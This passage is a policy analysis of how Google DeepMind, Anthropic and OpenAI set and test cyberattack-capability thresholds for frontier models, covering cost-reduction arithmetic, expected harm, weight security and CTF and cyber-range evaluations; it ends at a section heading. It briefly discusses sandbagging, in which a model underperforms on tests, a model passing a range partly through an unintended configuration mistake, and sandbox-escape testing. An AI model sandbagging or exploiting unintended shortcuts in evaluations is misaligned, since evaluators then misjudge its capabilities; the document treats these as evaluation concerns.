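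| Phase (invented figures) | Cost without AI | Cost in case A | Cost in case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | $15,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Weaponisation | $40,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Delivery | $5,000 | $5,000 | $2,500 |
| Exploitation | $25,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Installation | $5,000 | $5,000 | $2,500 |
| Command and control | $5,000 | $5,000 | $2,500 |
| Actions on objectives | $5,000 | $5,000 | $2,500 |
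| **Total** | **$100,000** | **$20,000** | **$10,000** |
| **Times cheaper** | | **5** | **10** |

The model in case A does 80% of the work, including all the hardest parts, but still falls well short of the old uplift level. However good it becomes at writing exploits, the attack cannot get more than five times cheaper, because the other four phases cost as much as before. The model in case B just reaches the level. Getting from a fivefold to a tenfold cost reduction therefore depends on phases that made up only a small share of the original cost.

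The averages from the expert survey give a similar result. If a model fully automated weaponisation and nothing else, an attack with the average cost shares would become only about 1.6 times cheaper. Fully automating the four most expensive phases would make it less than six times cheaper. To pass ten, the model would also have to automate the fifth most expensive phase, delivery. No real attack has exactly these shares, but they indicate how demanding "an order of magnitude" was as a threshold for the whole attack.

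The calculation also leaves out the cost of AI. In case B, $5,000 of model fees would reduce the factor from 10 to under 7. It does not account for attackers using the same malicious software against many victims, which spreads the cost of weaponisation and makes the remaining phases more important. It also leaves out time, which matters because an attack that takes two days instead of two months gives defenders less chance to notice it, whatever it costs.

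Estimating *a*ᵢ is the hardest part. Rodriguez and colleagues list several measures that could help, including how long the model takes compared with a person and whether it can repeat the task against many targets. They mostly report success rates on hacking challenges, and they show the possible savings as a heat map of attack types and phases. A model that solves 30% of the malware challenges has not necessarily removed 30% of the cost of writing malware. It might remove almost none if an expert still has to do the difficult part, or most of it if the attacker can retry until something works.

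### From cheaper attacks to added harm

The definition in force since September 2025 also requires relating the attacker's costs to the victims' losses. In the simplest form, expected harm is the number of attempts multiplied by the success rate and the damage from each success. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that attackers make 10 high-impact attempts a year, 2% succeed and each success does $500 million of damage. Expected harm is 10 × 0.02 × $500 million, or $100 million a year. If a model makes attacks cheap enough for attackers to try 20 times a year, with the same success rate and damage, expected harm rises to $200 million a year, of which the model has added $100 million.

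How much harm a saving adds depends on what was limiting the attackers. If it was only money, and they spend the same total as before, the fivefold saving in case A lets them make 50 attempts instead of 10. Expected harm rises to $500 million, even though the model would have fallen short of the old threshold. A tenfold saving might add no harm if the attackers were short of something else, such as people who can launder the ransoms. A model can also add harm without making each attempt cheaper, by helping attackers choose the systems a hospital needs most.

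Defenders' use of AI also affects how much harm is added. If hospitals use AI to find and patch their own weaknesses, and the attack success rate falls from 2% to 1%, then 20 attempts do no more expected harm than the original 10. Google does not explain in the framework whether its baseline without generative AI excludes defenders' AI as well as attackers'. If it does, a fair comparison has to count both sides' gains, and a very capable model could in principle add no harm.

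"Additional expected harm at severe scale" is also ambiguous. It could mean that the added harm, averaged over all possible outcomes, must itself be severe, or that the model must make severe events more likely. A model that raises the yearly chance of a $200 billion attack from 0.1% to 0.2% adds $200 million of expected harm, which may not be severe, but it doubles the chance of a catastrophe. The same model could therefore meet the definition under the second reading and not the first. Although the definition permits either reading, Google's conditions for releasing a model fit the second better, because in version 3.0 they require that the increase in the likelihood of severe harm be acceptably low.

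Damage is also hard to measure after an attack. Rodriguez and colleagues note that companies may overstate their losses, because some of the revenue they lose goes to a competitor, while the effects on suppliers and customers may be understated. They also included state-level espionage among the reasons for choosing an attack, and it is hard to put a price on stolen government personnel files.

### What the new wording gained and lost

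The best reason for the change is that people care about harm, and a saving is only an indirect sign of it. Google conceded in version 2.0 that it was unclear how far its levels would translate into real-world harm. According to the Google DeepMind report on Gemini 3 Pro, the newer method assesses added harm more directly, "rather than primarily focusing on model capability in isolation". With this method, Google can also count a threefold saving on a devastating attack, which the old uplift level excluded, and disregard a tenfold saving on an attack that almost nobody wants to carry out.

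However, Google dropped a number that outsiders could have checked. A university team could have asked its own experts to estimate the cost of the same thirteen attacks, had people work through the expensive phases with and without the model, and calculated a factor of, say, 4 or 12. The team and Google might have disagreed about the inputs, but each would have known where the other went wrong. To check the current level, the team would have to forecast how attackers and defenders will behave and compare the result with a standard of severity that Google has not published.

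The loss should not be exaggerated. The old autonomy level had no number either, only the word "drastically", and the uplift level always depended on expert estimates that Google mostly did not publish. But a threshold with a number limits how far a company can shift its judgement without anyone noticing. The definitions do affect the results. In biology, Google had reported an alert for an earlier Gemini model but reported none for Gemini 3 Pro under the revised framework.

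Google still measures cost, and says the overall aim of its cyber tests is to learn how much cheaper a model would make high-impact attacks on average. It must then judge whether that saving would add harm at severe scale, but it has not published a method for doing so. It acknowledges in the framework that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis". The GovAI commentary also finds that the framework relies on internal judgement with limited accountability to outsiders, and notes that Google does not commit to when or how it would involve external experts.

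The newer definition gives a better reason to worry about a model but works less well as a threshold. Google could have kept the advantages of both definitions by publishing each model's estimated cost factor alongside its judgement about harm. The official could then see whether a new rating reflected a more capable model or a change in Google's view of the world.

### Why Google recommends only moderate security

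For each critical capability level, Google recommends a security level for protecting the model's weights, using a scale from RAND, an American research organisation. Google DeepMind's *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) presented version 2.0 as setting out stronger security protocols, but Google recommended only security level 2 for both cyber capability levels. It recommended levels 3 and 4 for models that could accelerate or automate AI research.

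Google argued in version 2.0 that the net harm from a theft would be unclear. A stolen model could help attackers work at scale, but models that capable might also improve defence. Stricter security slows a company's own researchers, and Google did not think the uncertain benefit justified the delay. In version 3.0 it accepted that well-resourced states might want such a model, but expected automated defence and "social adaptation" to limit the damage if one leaked.

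This argument is reasonable for the long run but weaker for the months just after a theft. Attackers could use the stolen weights at once, while a hospital would have to wait for its suppliers' patches, test them on medical equipment and find a time to switch the machines off. A model also reaches this level only if it adds harm at severe scale. If Google expects defenders to cancel out most of that harm, it is not obvious why the model would have met the definition. Most likely, adaptation reduces the harm without eliminating it, but Google does not estimate the harm or how much adaptation would reduce it.

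In version 3.1, Google DeepMind raised the recommendation to "Security Level 2+" and kept its reasons for going no higher. The added measures are meant to stop insiders and well-funded groups that do not work for a state. They may include background checks on staff with sensitive access, a team dedicated to insider threats, and specialists who look for intruders around the clock. They are not designed to stop the states that Google says may be interested in such a model.

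Google describes these recommendations as minimums for the whole industry and expects its own security to exceed them in many cases. It also allows itself to fall below them, for instance if other public models are equally capable and less protected, or if the benefits of releasing the weights openly outweigh the risks.

Before Google generally releases a model that has reached the cyber level, it must prepare a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, and an internal body must approve it. The safety case may take into account what rival models already offer. Google can therefore release a model that reached the level because it adds severe harm compared with a world without generative AI, if it adds little harm beyond what existing models already make possible.

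## Anthropic's policy: cyber operations watched without a fixed threshold

OpenAI and Google DeepMind each define a level of cyber danger and attach safeguards to it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy described a worrying cyber capability in 2024 and 2025 but attached no safeguards to it, and since February 2026 the policy's list of thresholds has left out cyberattacks. Even so, Anthropic kept a model off general sale in April 2026, largely because it was so good at hacking. The hospital official could learn a good deal about that model from what Anthropic published, but she could not look up which level it had reached.

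### The Cyber Operations entry

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) sets thresholds for weapons of mass destruction and for the automation of AI research. It also keeps a separate list of capabilities that need "significant investigation" and might need stronger safeguards. The only item on the list is Cyber Operations, defined as the ability to "significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks". Its three examples are discovering new chains of zero-day exploits, developing complex malware, and running extensive network intrusions that are hard to detect. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025), from six weeks earlier, has the same entry, and the policy's changelog lists no change to it after version 2.0 of October 2024.

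The word "enhance" makes this description broader than OpenAI's High level, because it covers a model that only speeds up human hackers. The words "sophisticated" and "destructive" make it narrower. An attack that encrypts a hospital's records is destructive, but it is hardly sophisticated if it starts with a stolen password and uses malware bought online. An intrusion that only copies files, like the espionage campaign Anthropic reported in November 2025, fits the third example better than the word "destructive". Anthropic also didn't specify the attacker's skill, the target's defences or the baseline for comparison. Such gaps matter in OpenAI's framework because safeguards depend on the rating, but Anthropic's policy attached no consequences to whether a model fitted the description.

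Anthropic committed to consult experts on how models might help attackers and defenders, and to consider giving users different levels of access or releasing models in phases. It also committed to test models "either pre- or post-deployment" and document any notable results, so it could have released a model before testing its hacking skills. It hoped to publish updates about every six months.

### The contrast with biological weapons

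The same policy did set fixed thresholds for biological weapons, which it grouped with chemical, radiological and nuclear ones. A model reached the lower threshold if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, make or obtain these weapons and use them. Anthropic then had to apply its "ASL-3" standards, which required safeguards that could withstand persistent attempts at misuse and security that could stop thieves who did not work for a state.

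As a precaution, the policy also required Anthropic to treat a model as having crossed the weapons threshold unless it could show that the model was far enough below it. Suppose that tests in the summer of 2025 had left Anthropic unsure both whether a new model could help a biology graduate make a pathogen and whether it could automate an attack on a hospital. Anthropic would have had to apply the stricter standards because of the doubt about the pathogen, but the doubt about the hospital attack would have required only that it keep investigating.

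GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic had also committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Missing the weapons standard could therefore trigger a pause, but no cyber result could, because there was no cyber threshold.

Anthropic said it treated cyber operations differently from weapons because defenders could use the same cyber capabilities as attackers, whereas it saw no clear reason to expect better defences to offset the danger from weapons. By the time a model had those cyber capabilities, it wrote, there might be evidence that stricter safeguards were unnecessary. Anthropic also wrote that the right threshold and safeguards for cyber were not yet clear. It presented this position as temporary and said it aimed to use its assessments to determine both in a future version of the policy.

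### Version 3.0 and its successors

The next rewrite of the policy, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), neither sets a threshold for Cyber Operations nor keeps it on a watch list. Of its four thresholds, two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns AI systems with the opportunity to sabotage something important, and one concerns the automation of research. Anthropic also removed radiological and nuclear weapons from the table.

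Anthropic gives no reason in the policy for removing cyber. It says it cannot yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which safeguards will then be needed. But this applies to all four thresholds it kept, so it does not explain why cyber has none.

| Version | Cyber | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 to 2.2, October 2024 to May 2025 | Named as a capability to investigate, with no threshold or required safeguards | Threshold with required safeguards |
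| 3.0, February 2026 | Not listed | Two thresholds, for known and novel weapons |
| 3.1 and 3.2, April 2026 | Not listed | As in 3.0 |
| 3.3, May 2026 | Not listed | Threshold for novel weapons rewritten |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Not listed | As in 3.3 |

Some of the policy's general language could still cover a cyberattack. Anthropic says the policy addresses catastrophic risks, meaning the most severe harms, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". An attack that shut down a continent's electricity for weeks might qualify, but extortion against a group of hospitals would not. The policy's Risk Reports must cover at least the four listed threats, so Anthropic can include cyber but doesn't have to.

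The more specific duties mostly depend on the four listed threats. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) requires the company to publish an extra analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model between Risk Reports, but the clause mentions only weapons, misalignment and automated research. For a model used only inside the company, hacking skill alone doesn't trigger an analysis. A Risk Report needs outside review only if it is heavily redacted and covers a model that has crossed the automated-research threshold, or if Anthropic's oversight trust requests a review. The commitments to delay development when Anthropic is ahead of its competitors, or when its competitors have stronger protections, also apply only to models that have crossed the automated-research threshold.

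Without a fixed threshold, Anthropic has discretion over whether to act. When it issued version 3.1 of the policy on 2 April 2026, it clarified that it could pause development whenever it thought this appropriate, even if the policy did not require it. Five days later, it announced a voluntary restriction.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has no cyber threshold, but its Frontier Compliance Framework, written to comply with a California AI transparency law, does address cyberattacks. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) dates the framework's publication to 19 December 2025. Anthropic says the framework covers "cyber offense" along with weapons, sabotage and loss of control, and sets out tiers for evaluating a model's capabilities in these areas.

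Oddly, the legal document covers more on cyber than the Responsible Scaling Policy does, although Anthropic describes the latter as its view of best practice, even where that goes beyond the law. The legal document also sets a much lower bar for catastrophe, similar to the 50 deaths or $1 billion in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes rules for large developers and names cyber as one of four catastrophic risks that those rules should address. Anthropic evidently thinks that cyberattacks can be catastrophic in some sense, but it has not explained in the Responsible Scaling Policy whether they can be catastrophic in that policy's sense.

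### What the tests of Claude Mythos Preview found

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, dated 7 April, describes the model's abilities and the safety tests Anthropic ran on it. It has a full chapter on cyber even though Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold. Anthropic called the model a "step-change" in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. With little human guidance, the model had found zero-days in major operating systems and web browsers, and in many cases had turned them into working proof-of-concept exploits.

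For earlier models, Anthropic relied on CTF-style challenges, including some from Cybench, a public set of 40 challenges from four competitions. Anthropic ran 35 of them, ten times each, and Mythos Preview solved every challenge on every attempt. A perfect score shows only that the challenges are too easy to measure the model, and Anthropic concluded that Cybench is no longer informative enough about the best models. Anthropic also found that its grading had marked some successful solutions as failures. Its revised scores for older models may therefore differ from the published ones, some of which were presumably too low.

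CyberGym, a harder test, consists of 1,507 tasks based on known vulnerabilities in real open-source software. In each task, the model receives a general description of a vulnerability and must reproduce it. With one attempt per task, Mythos Preview scored 83%, compared with 67% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 and 65% for the earlier Claude Sonnet 4.6. The test measures the ability to find a flaw that someone has already described, which is easier than finding an unknown one.

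Anthropic also tested whether the model could turn flaws into exploits. It had earlier worked with Mozilla to find and fix vulnerabilities in the Firefox 147 browser. In that work, Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit only twice in several hundred attempts. For the new test, Anthropic gave each model 50 categories of crashes that Opus 4.6 had found and asked it to build an exploit that could read a secret and copy it elsewhere. It ran five trials per category, 250 in all. A trial scored 1 for full control, 0.5 for partial control and 0 for no progress.

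Mythos Preview did far better than the earlier models, but almost all its successes used the same two bugs, whichever category it started from. The 250 trials were therefore more like repeated attempts at two problems than attempts at 50 different ones. Anthropic repeated the test without crashes from those two bugs, and Mythos Preview still outperformed the other models. Across the tests, it exploited four distinct bugs, while Opus 4.6 could exploit only one, and not reliably. Sonnet 4.6 did better without the top two bugs than with them. Anthropic suspects that it had recognised them as promising, wasted its effort on them, and explored more widely once they were gone.

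The Firefox test was also easier than a real attack because it used the part of the browser that runs web pages' code, without the sandbox that normally confines that code or the browser's other defences. An attacker trying to take over a hospital computer through Firefox would need to get past those too.

Outside testers tried an early version of the model on cyber ranges. It was the first model to complete one of their private ranges from start to finish, and it completed a simulated attack on a corporate network that they estimated would take an expert more than ten hours. It failed on a range that simulated operational technology, the systems that control physical equipment. It also found no new way out of a properly configured sandbox with up-to-date patches. (The UK AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview as well.)

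According to the card, these outside tests indicate that the model can carry out autonomous attacks from start to finish on "at least small-scale enterprise networks with weak security posture". This is the most useful sentence in the card for the hospital official, because she can compare her own network with the signs of weak security that the card lists: no active defences, minimal monitoring and slow response. She could not make that comparison with "reasonably hardened". The card also notes that the ranges lacked many of the defensive tools found on real networks, so the result does not show that the model would succeed against a well-monitored hospital.

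The results could also understate the model's ability. Its performance was still improving when it reached the limit on how much text it could process, so a higher limit would probably have produced better results. Epoch AI, a research organisation, distinguishes an early version of Mythos Preview from a much stronger one that Anthropic gave to its partners in April. If the outside testers had the same early version, they tested a weaker model than the partners received.

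### Restricted access without a rating

Anthropic offered Mythos Preview only to selected organisations that maintain important software, under a programme called Project Glasswing. The programme's terms limited them to cybersecurity work. Anthropic said the model's cybersecurity skills could also speed up attacks if it were broadly available. It wanted defenders to use those skills first.

Anthropic states in a footnote that this decision "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". Elsewhere in the card, it assesses the risks the policy lists and concludes that catastrophic risks remain low. That assessment has no entry for cyber, so someone who read only that part of the card would not learn why Anthropic had withheld the model.

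The withdrawn Cyber Operations entry would have suited the situation well. Its first example was new zero-day exploit chains, and it listed tiered access restrictions among the measures for Anthropic to consider. Anthropic replaced the policy containing that entry on 24 February 2026, the same day it made an early version of Mythos Preview available internally. There is no evidence that the two events were connected. In April, Anthropic did roughly what the old entry had suggested, although its policy no longer included that suggestion.

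Anthropic also monitored how its partners used the model. It sorted risky activity into three categories: prohibited uses, such as developing computer worms; high-risk uses that are sometimes legitimate, such as developing exploits; and common uses with some potential for harm, such as looking for vulnerabilities. It did not automatically block any of these, because trusted defenders needed some of them. For models on general release, it planned to block the prohibited uses and, in most cases, the high-risk ones.

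Later releases built on this approach. Anthropic made Fable 5 available worldwide, and SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that Anthropic sorts cyber requests to the model into four groups, from prohibited to benign, and allows, monitors or blocks each group. Claude Mythos 5.1, described in a September 2026 system card, is one of two versions of the same model and has the looser safeguards. Anthropic gives direct access to it only to vetted people and organisations, although its capabilities also power a security product for all Anthropic's enterprise customers.

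In cyber, Anthropic therefore distinguishes between requests and between users. These distinctions probably do more to protect a hospital day to day than a label on the model would. But they take effect only once Anthropic has decided to release a model to somebody, and they do not determine how capable a model may become before Anthropic must justify releasing it.

### The case for having no threshold

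The main argument against a fixed threshold is the one Anthropic made in 2025, that defenders need the same skills as attackers. If a threshold automatically kept a skilled model from everyone, software makers would have to find flaws in their own software without it, while attackers waited for a less careful developer to release something similar. This concern is practical, since partners joined Project Glasswing to use the model on their own systems.

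But a threshold does not have to deny defenders access. Under the weapons thresholds of 2024 and 2025, Anthropic could already give sufficiently trusted users access with lighter safeguards, based on access controls and monitoring. It could have done the same under a cyber threshold. The need to help defenders is a better reason to choose the safeguards carefully than to have no threshold.

Another argument against a fixed threshold is that harm depends heavily on the target, but a threshold can specify the target. Anthropic has not given this argument as a reason, though its results illustrate the problem. Mythos Preview could take over a simulated corporate network but could not complete the simulation of industrial equipment, a difference that matters to power station operators and that a single danger rating would hide. The card's sentence about small networks with weak security does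 specify the target, and Anthropic could have written a threshold in the same style.

The best argument for Anthropic's position is that cyber thresholds quickly become outdated. According to SecurityBrief UK, Anthropic made a similar point when it published a draft scale for rating jailbreaks, the tricks people use to get around a model's restrictions. Its example was Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in 2021. A model that found the flaw before then would have given attackers a great advantage, but one that finds it now adds nothing because ordinary scanning tools can find it too. A company with an outdated threshold would have to apply costly safeguards to harmless models or ignore its own rule.

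Anthropic has had this problem with biology. In February 2026 it defined the threshold for novel weapons as the ability to "significantly help" certain threat actors. By April it acknowledged that, on a very literal reading, Mythos Preview and many other models already met this definition because they made such people more productive in general. Anthropic had meant something much more demanding. In May it rewrote the threshold to require that a model replace scarce experts, perhaps only hundreds of whom exist, for a well-resourced team that otherwise has access only to the best AI models of 2023.

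This episode shows that early definitions can fail, but that a company can repair them in public. Anyone can compare the February and May texts and judge whether Anthropic clarified the threshold or changed it so that a model would not cross it. For cyber, there is no earlier text to compare. The draft jailbreak scale also weakens the argument that a fixed threshold would become outdated, since Anthropic rates a technique as severe only if it goes beyond what is widely available or greatly reduces the skill, time or money an attacker needs. Anthropic could use a similar moving baseline for models.

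### The case against

The most serious objection to the policy is that it fixes no consequence in advance. Anthropic's treatment of Mythos Preview was cautious, and stricter than OpenAI's framework requires for a High model. But Anthropic could have made the opposite decision without breaking its Responsible Scaling Policy. If a competitor had put an equally capable model on general sale in May and Anthropic had started to lose customers, the policy's thresholds would not have stopped Anthropic from releasing Mythos Preview to everyone the following week. Discretion protects the public least when a company has strong reasons to release a model, which is also when a threshold is most useful.

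Outsiders also cannot tell when a model has crossed a cyber threshold, because Anthropic has not published one in the policy. In the September card, Anthropic judges that Mythos 5.1 has reached the lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons but not the higher one. A biologist can look up both definitions and dispute that judgment. "Step-change" cannot be checked in the same way, and the official cannot use it to predict whether the next model will be treated like Mythos Preview or sold to the general public. In version 3.0, Anthropic acknowledges a related weakness of flexible rules, which is that developers may have very different views of what counts as good risk assessment. It thinks the best remedy is for third parties to judge developers' arguments. To do that for cyber, they would first need to know what claim Anthropic was trying to establish.

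On balance, the case against having no fixed cyber threshold is stronger, mainly because of how Anthropic now writes its thresholds. In 2025 it could reasonably object that it did not know which safeguards a cyber threshold should require. Since version 3.0, its policy has not set out a fixed list of controls for future capability levels, an approach Anthropic came to regard as "overly rigid". Instead, the policy describes the argument that a developer should be able to make for each threshold. A cyber threshold could take the same form. Once a model could find and exploit zero-days in widely used software with little human help, Anthropic would have to argue publicly that its release plan would not make catastrophic attacks significantly more likely. The plan could still give defenders early access. Anthropic made a large part of that argument for Mythos Preview without a threshold requiring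 it, so the extra burden would have been small.

Anthropic could argue that even very damaging cyberattacks fall short of the existential threats and global destabilisation that the policy is meant to prevent, but it does not give that reason in the policy. It would be a coherent reason for leaving cyber out, and the official could then understand that the policy was never meant to cover an attack on her hospitals.

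## What cyber test scores can and cannot show about a threshold

A test score supports a rating only if the tested skill has a clear connection to the capability in the threshold. A low score rules out the capability if the capability requires that skill, but a high score establishes the capability only if the skill is also sufficient for it. Most cyber tests are better at ruling out a capability than at establishing one, which met developers' needs as long as their models scored poorly.

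### Ruling out and establishing

Suppose a threshold describes a model that can carry out a whole extortion attack on a hospital, and that such an attack requires moving from one computer to another. If the model fails a good test of that step, the developer can rule out the whole attack. If it passes, the developer knows only that the model can do that step, and the model may still be unable to get into the hospital's network or hide from the people monitoring it.

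Ruling out a threshold because a model lacks a necessary skill can go wrong in two ways. The skill may not be necessary, since a model that cannot write an exploit might still get in with a stolen password. Or the testers may not have brought out everything the model can do. To reduce the second problem, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has testers approximate what a capable adversary could get from the model. They use the most powerful settings, a version that almost never refuses, and the best available scaffold, the software that lets a model run tools and keep track of its work. If OpenAI planned to release the weights, the testers might also retrain the model for hacking.

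Even then, OpenAI treats any one-time test as a lower bound, because people keep finding better ways to use a model after its release. Taken literally, a score of 27% would mean "at least 27%", which doesn't rule out any higher score. In practice, the developer needs a margin between the score and the level that would worry it, wide enough to cover improvements users may find before the next test. OpenAI says it takes this uncertainty into account but doesn't specify a margin. It also plans for sandbagging, in which a model does worse in tests than it would in real use. Testers must then overcome the sandbagging or use a cautious upper estimate of the model's ability.

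OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" for its automated tests in advance. A model that reaches one may have reached the capability threshold, and the Safety Advisory Group can then ask for a "deep dive", such as an investigation by human hackers or an outside laboratory. The final determination reflects "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". Setting indicative thresholds in advance makes it harder for a company to change them after seeing an inconvenient score. Outsiders benefit less from this because, in its written discussions of its cyber results, OpenAI reports whether a model reached the indicative thresholds but not what they were.

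### OpenAI's test suite in 2025

According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model released in November 2025, the company chose its three cyber tests based on a study of past incidents that caused severe harm. It found that each incident required three skills: finding advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to spread the damage or avoid detection.

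| Test | What the model has to do | How OpenAI counts attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Professional CTF challenges | Retrieve flags by breaking into websites and programs, analysing software or defeating encryption | 16 runs of each challenge, scored by success within 12 attempts |
| CVE-Bench | Find and exploit real flaws in open-source web applications | Success on a single attempt |
| Cyber range | Carry out a multi-step operation on a simulated network | Pass or fail for each scenario over 16 trials |

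The CTF challenges came from public sources. An OpenAI security expert judged which ones demanded professional knowledge, and each had to involve at least two linked steps that nobody could copy from a textbook. OpenAI used to report results on high-school and college challenges too, but stopped as its models improved. In its December 2025 blog post, OpenAI reported that CTF performance had risen from 27% for GPT-5 in August to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November.

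OpenAI attributed part of the improvement to "compaction", which lets a model continue a task after it has filled its context window, the amount of text it can handle at once. Hacking tools produce long logs, so a model without compaction may fill its window before it has tried every path. The newer model therefore did better partly because it could work for longer, not necessarily because it knew more about hacking, though real attackers would also benefit from a model that can work for longer.

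CVE-Bench is named after the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. OpenAI ran 34 of its 40 challenges in the benchmark's "zero-day" configuration, where the model receives neither a description of the flaw nor the application's source code. The term "zero-day" is misleading here because the flaws are already public, so a model may have read about them during training. OpenAI's experts also considered them relatively straightforward. A good score is therefore weak evidence that a model can find the unknown flaws OpenAI's Critical level refers to. OpenAI used the test mainly to measure consistency.

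The range results improved sharply. GPT-5 failed all four scenarios for which the November card gives it a result. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max passed those four and two new ones. It completed another new scenario partly by exploiting an unintended configuration mistake, which OpenAI recorded as a partial success. It failed the remaining scenario, which required gaining wider permissions on a remote machine over an unreliable connection.

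OpenAI wrote that excelling on all three tests is "necessary but not sufficient" for a High rating. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max fell short of OpenAI's mark on the CTF test, and on CVE-Bench it made too many mistakes for the sustained operations that High implies. The Safety Advisory Group recommended against rating it High.

The "necessary" half of OpenAI's statement is more doubtful than the "not sufficient" half, which is easy to accept. It is based on past attacks by people, who cannot easily repeat a complicated attack a thousand times, as even an inconsistent model might. OpenAI's definition of High also joins its two main conditions with "or". A model that could find and exploit valuable flaws but could not navigate a large network would meet the second condition and might still fail the range. If OpenAI applied the rule mechanically, it could exclude a model that fits its own definition, so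 the final judgement has to correct for this. The Safety Advisory Group may have had a similar concern, since it recommended exploring ways to assess cyber harm beyond the two in the framework.

GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored almost three times as high as GPT-5 on OpenAI's capture-the-flag (CTF) test. But Irregular, an outside company that tests AI models for security risks, found that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was about as capable as GPT-5 or slightly less so. Both models solved 17 of Irregular's 18 easy challenges. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max solved 9 of the 17 medium challenges and none of the 6 hard ones, while GPT-5 solved 11 medium challenges and 1 hard one.

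Irregular had little time to experiment with compaction, so it may have underestimated the newer model. It also used different challenges and reported average success rates, which depend more on consistency than a score based on 12 attempts does. Whatever the explanation, a rise of 49 percentage points on one test was not repeated on another test of broadly the same skills. Irregular had concluded that GPT-5, the earlier model, was smarter than its predecessors but "still falls short of being a dependable offensive security tool".

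### One success in many attempts

A model that rarely succeeds can get an excellent score if the testers count its best attempt. If it succeeds with probability *p* each time, and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

If a model has a 3% chance of success on each independent attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once is 26% over 10 attempts and 99.8% over 200, even though its hacking ability is the same in both cases.

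On a hospital's live network, a failed attempt may raise an alarm. Suppose there is a 20% chance that somebody notices each failure and shuts the intruder out. The intruder gets another attempt only if the current one fails (97%) and nobody notices (80%), which happens 77.6% of the time. With no limit on attempts, the chance of eventual success is 0.03 / (1 − 0.776), or about 13%.

| Attempts allowed (illustrative figures) | Failures have no consequences | Each failure has a 20% chance of ending the attack |
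|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 3% |
| 10 | 26% | 12% |
| 200 | 99.8% | 13% |

In the right-hand column, extra attempts soon stop helping. The attacker would gain more from being quieter or from succeeding more often.

Which column is more appropriate depends on the stage of the attack. An attacker who obtains a copy of the hospital's software can test exploits on his own computer for weeks without anyone at the hospital knowing, so a score that allows many attempts suits that work. Once he is inside the hospital's network, the right-hand column is more realistic. Even with a 13% success rate, an attacker who tried 1,000 similar hospitals would expect to break into about 130, provided that an alarm at one did not warn the others.

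OpenAI's CTF rule therefore suits exploit development fairly well. Its range rule is stranger, because one success in 16 trials counts as a pass even though a range represents an operation in which failures would be visible. A model that succeeds in 5% of trials has a 56% chance of passing a scenario.

The rule makes more sense as a way to rule out a capability, since a model that fails under such generous conditions has probably not mastered the scenario. But a model with a 10% success rate would still have a 19% chance of failing all 16 trials, and an attacker could make more than 16 attempts.

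No one can convert a single-attempt score into a many-attempt score without knowing how the successes are distributed across challenges. Suppose two models each succeed in 10% of their attempts across 100 challenges. One always solves the same ten and never solves the rest, so it still scores 10% when it has 12 attempts at each challenge. The other has a 10% chance of success on every attempt at every challenge, so it scores about 72% with 12 attempts at each.

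Testers also use different scoring rules. In its report on *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google counts a challenge as solved if at least one attempt succeeds. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a study of what security agents cost to run, averages the results of three separate runs on challenges from Cybench, the public set that Anthropic also used. A model that scores 50% under the first rule may be much less reliable than one that scores 50% under the second.

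### What the challenges leave out

The player in a CTF challenge starts with information that an attacker would have to find. According to *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026), the typical challenge has a target that is known in advance and isolated from other machines, with a guaranteed vulnerability and no active defences.

CTF challenges also have an artificial objective, because the model knows it is looking for a flag and usually knows when it has found one. Someone extorting a hospital has to work out which records or machines the hospital cannot do without, and perhaps where it keeps its backups. OpenAI adds that CTF challenges do not test the ability to deceive staff, maintain a false identity or adapt to an opponent, all of which can turn a single exploit into a campaign.

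Test scores also don't show how well an agent avoids detection. *StealthBench* (2026) argues that existing benchmarks measure what hacking agents achieve but not how they achieve it. An agent that scans every machine at full speed can get the same score as one that makes three careful connections, but a competent hospital security team might stop the first agent within ten minutes.

Some developers now list these gaps themselves. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives the developer's results on 50 challenges supplied by Irregular and states that the challenges did not test persistence, large-scale discovery of new vulnerabilities, or operations against hardened real-world targets. Like OpenAI, the report calls strong results "necessary but not sufficient" evidence that a model would help real attackers.

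A model's training data may also include the answers, because competitors publish their solutions after a contest. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) cites an experiment by Lee, Bae and Yun in which agents solved 14.4% of the challenges in a reused public set but only 6.3% in live competitions. Giving an agent web search raised its score from 12.59% to 24.07%, and several of the flags it submitted came from solutions published online.

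Memory may not account for the whole gap between 14.4% and 6.3%, since the live challenges may have been harder. But the figures are a good reason to check how an agent obtained a flag before crediting it with a skill. OpenAI's professional challenges were also public, so part of the 76% score could reflect recall. The rise to that score still reflects some real skill, because a model without any would struggle to follow a remembered solution through several steps.

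The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that tests can also understate real-world risk when the model gets stuck on something a person could easily handle. For example, an agent might write a difficult exploit and then give up because it mistyped a file name. It would fail the test, but a criminal supervising it would correct the name and continue.

A developer needs a controlled trial with people to measure that kind of teamwork. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) lists such trials among its evaluation methods. CTF challenges and cyber ranges that a model attempts alone can miss much of the uplift that a trial with people would find.

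### What ranges add

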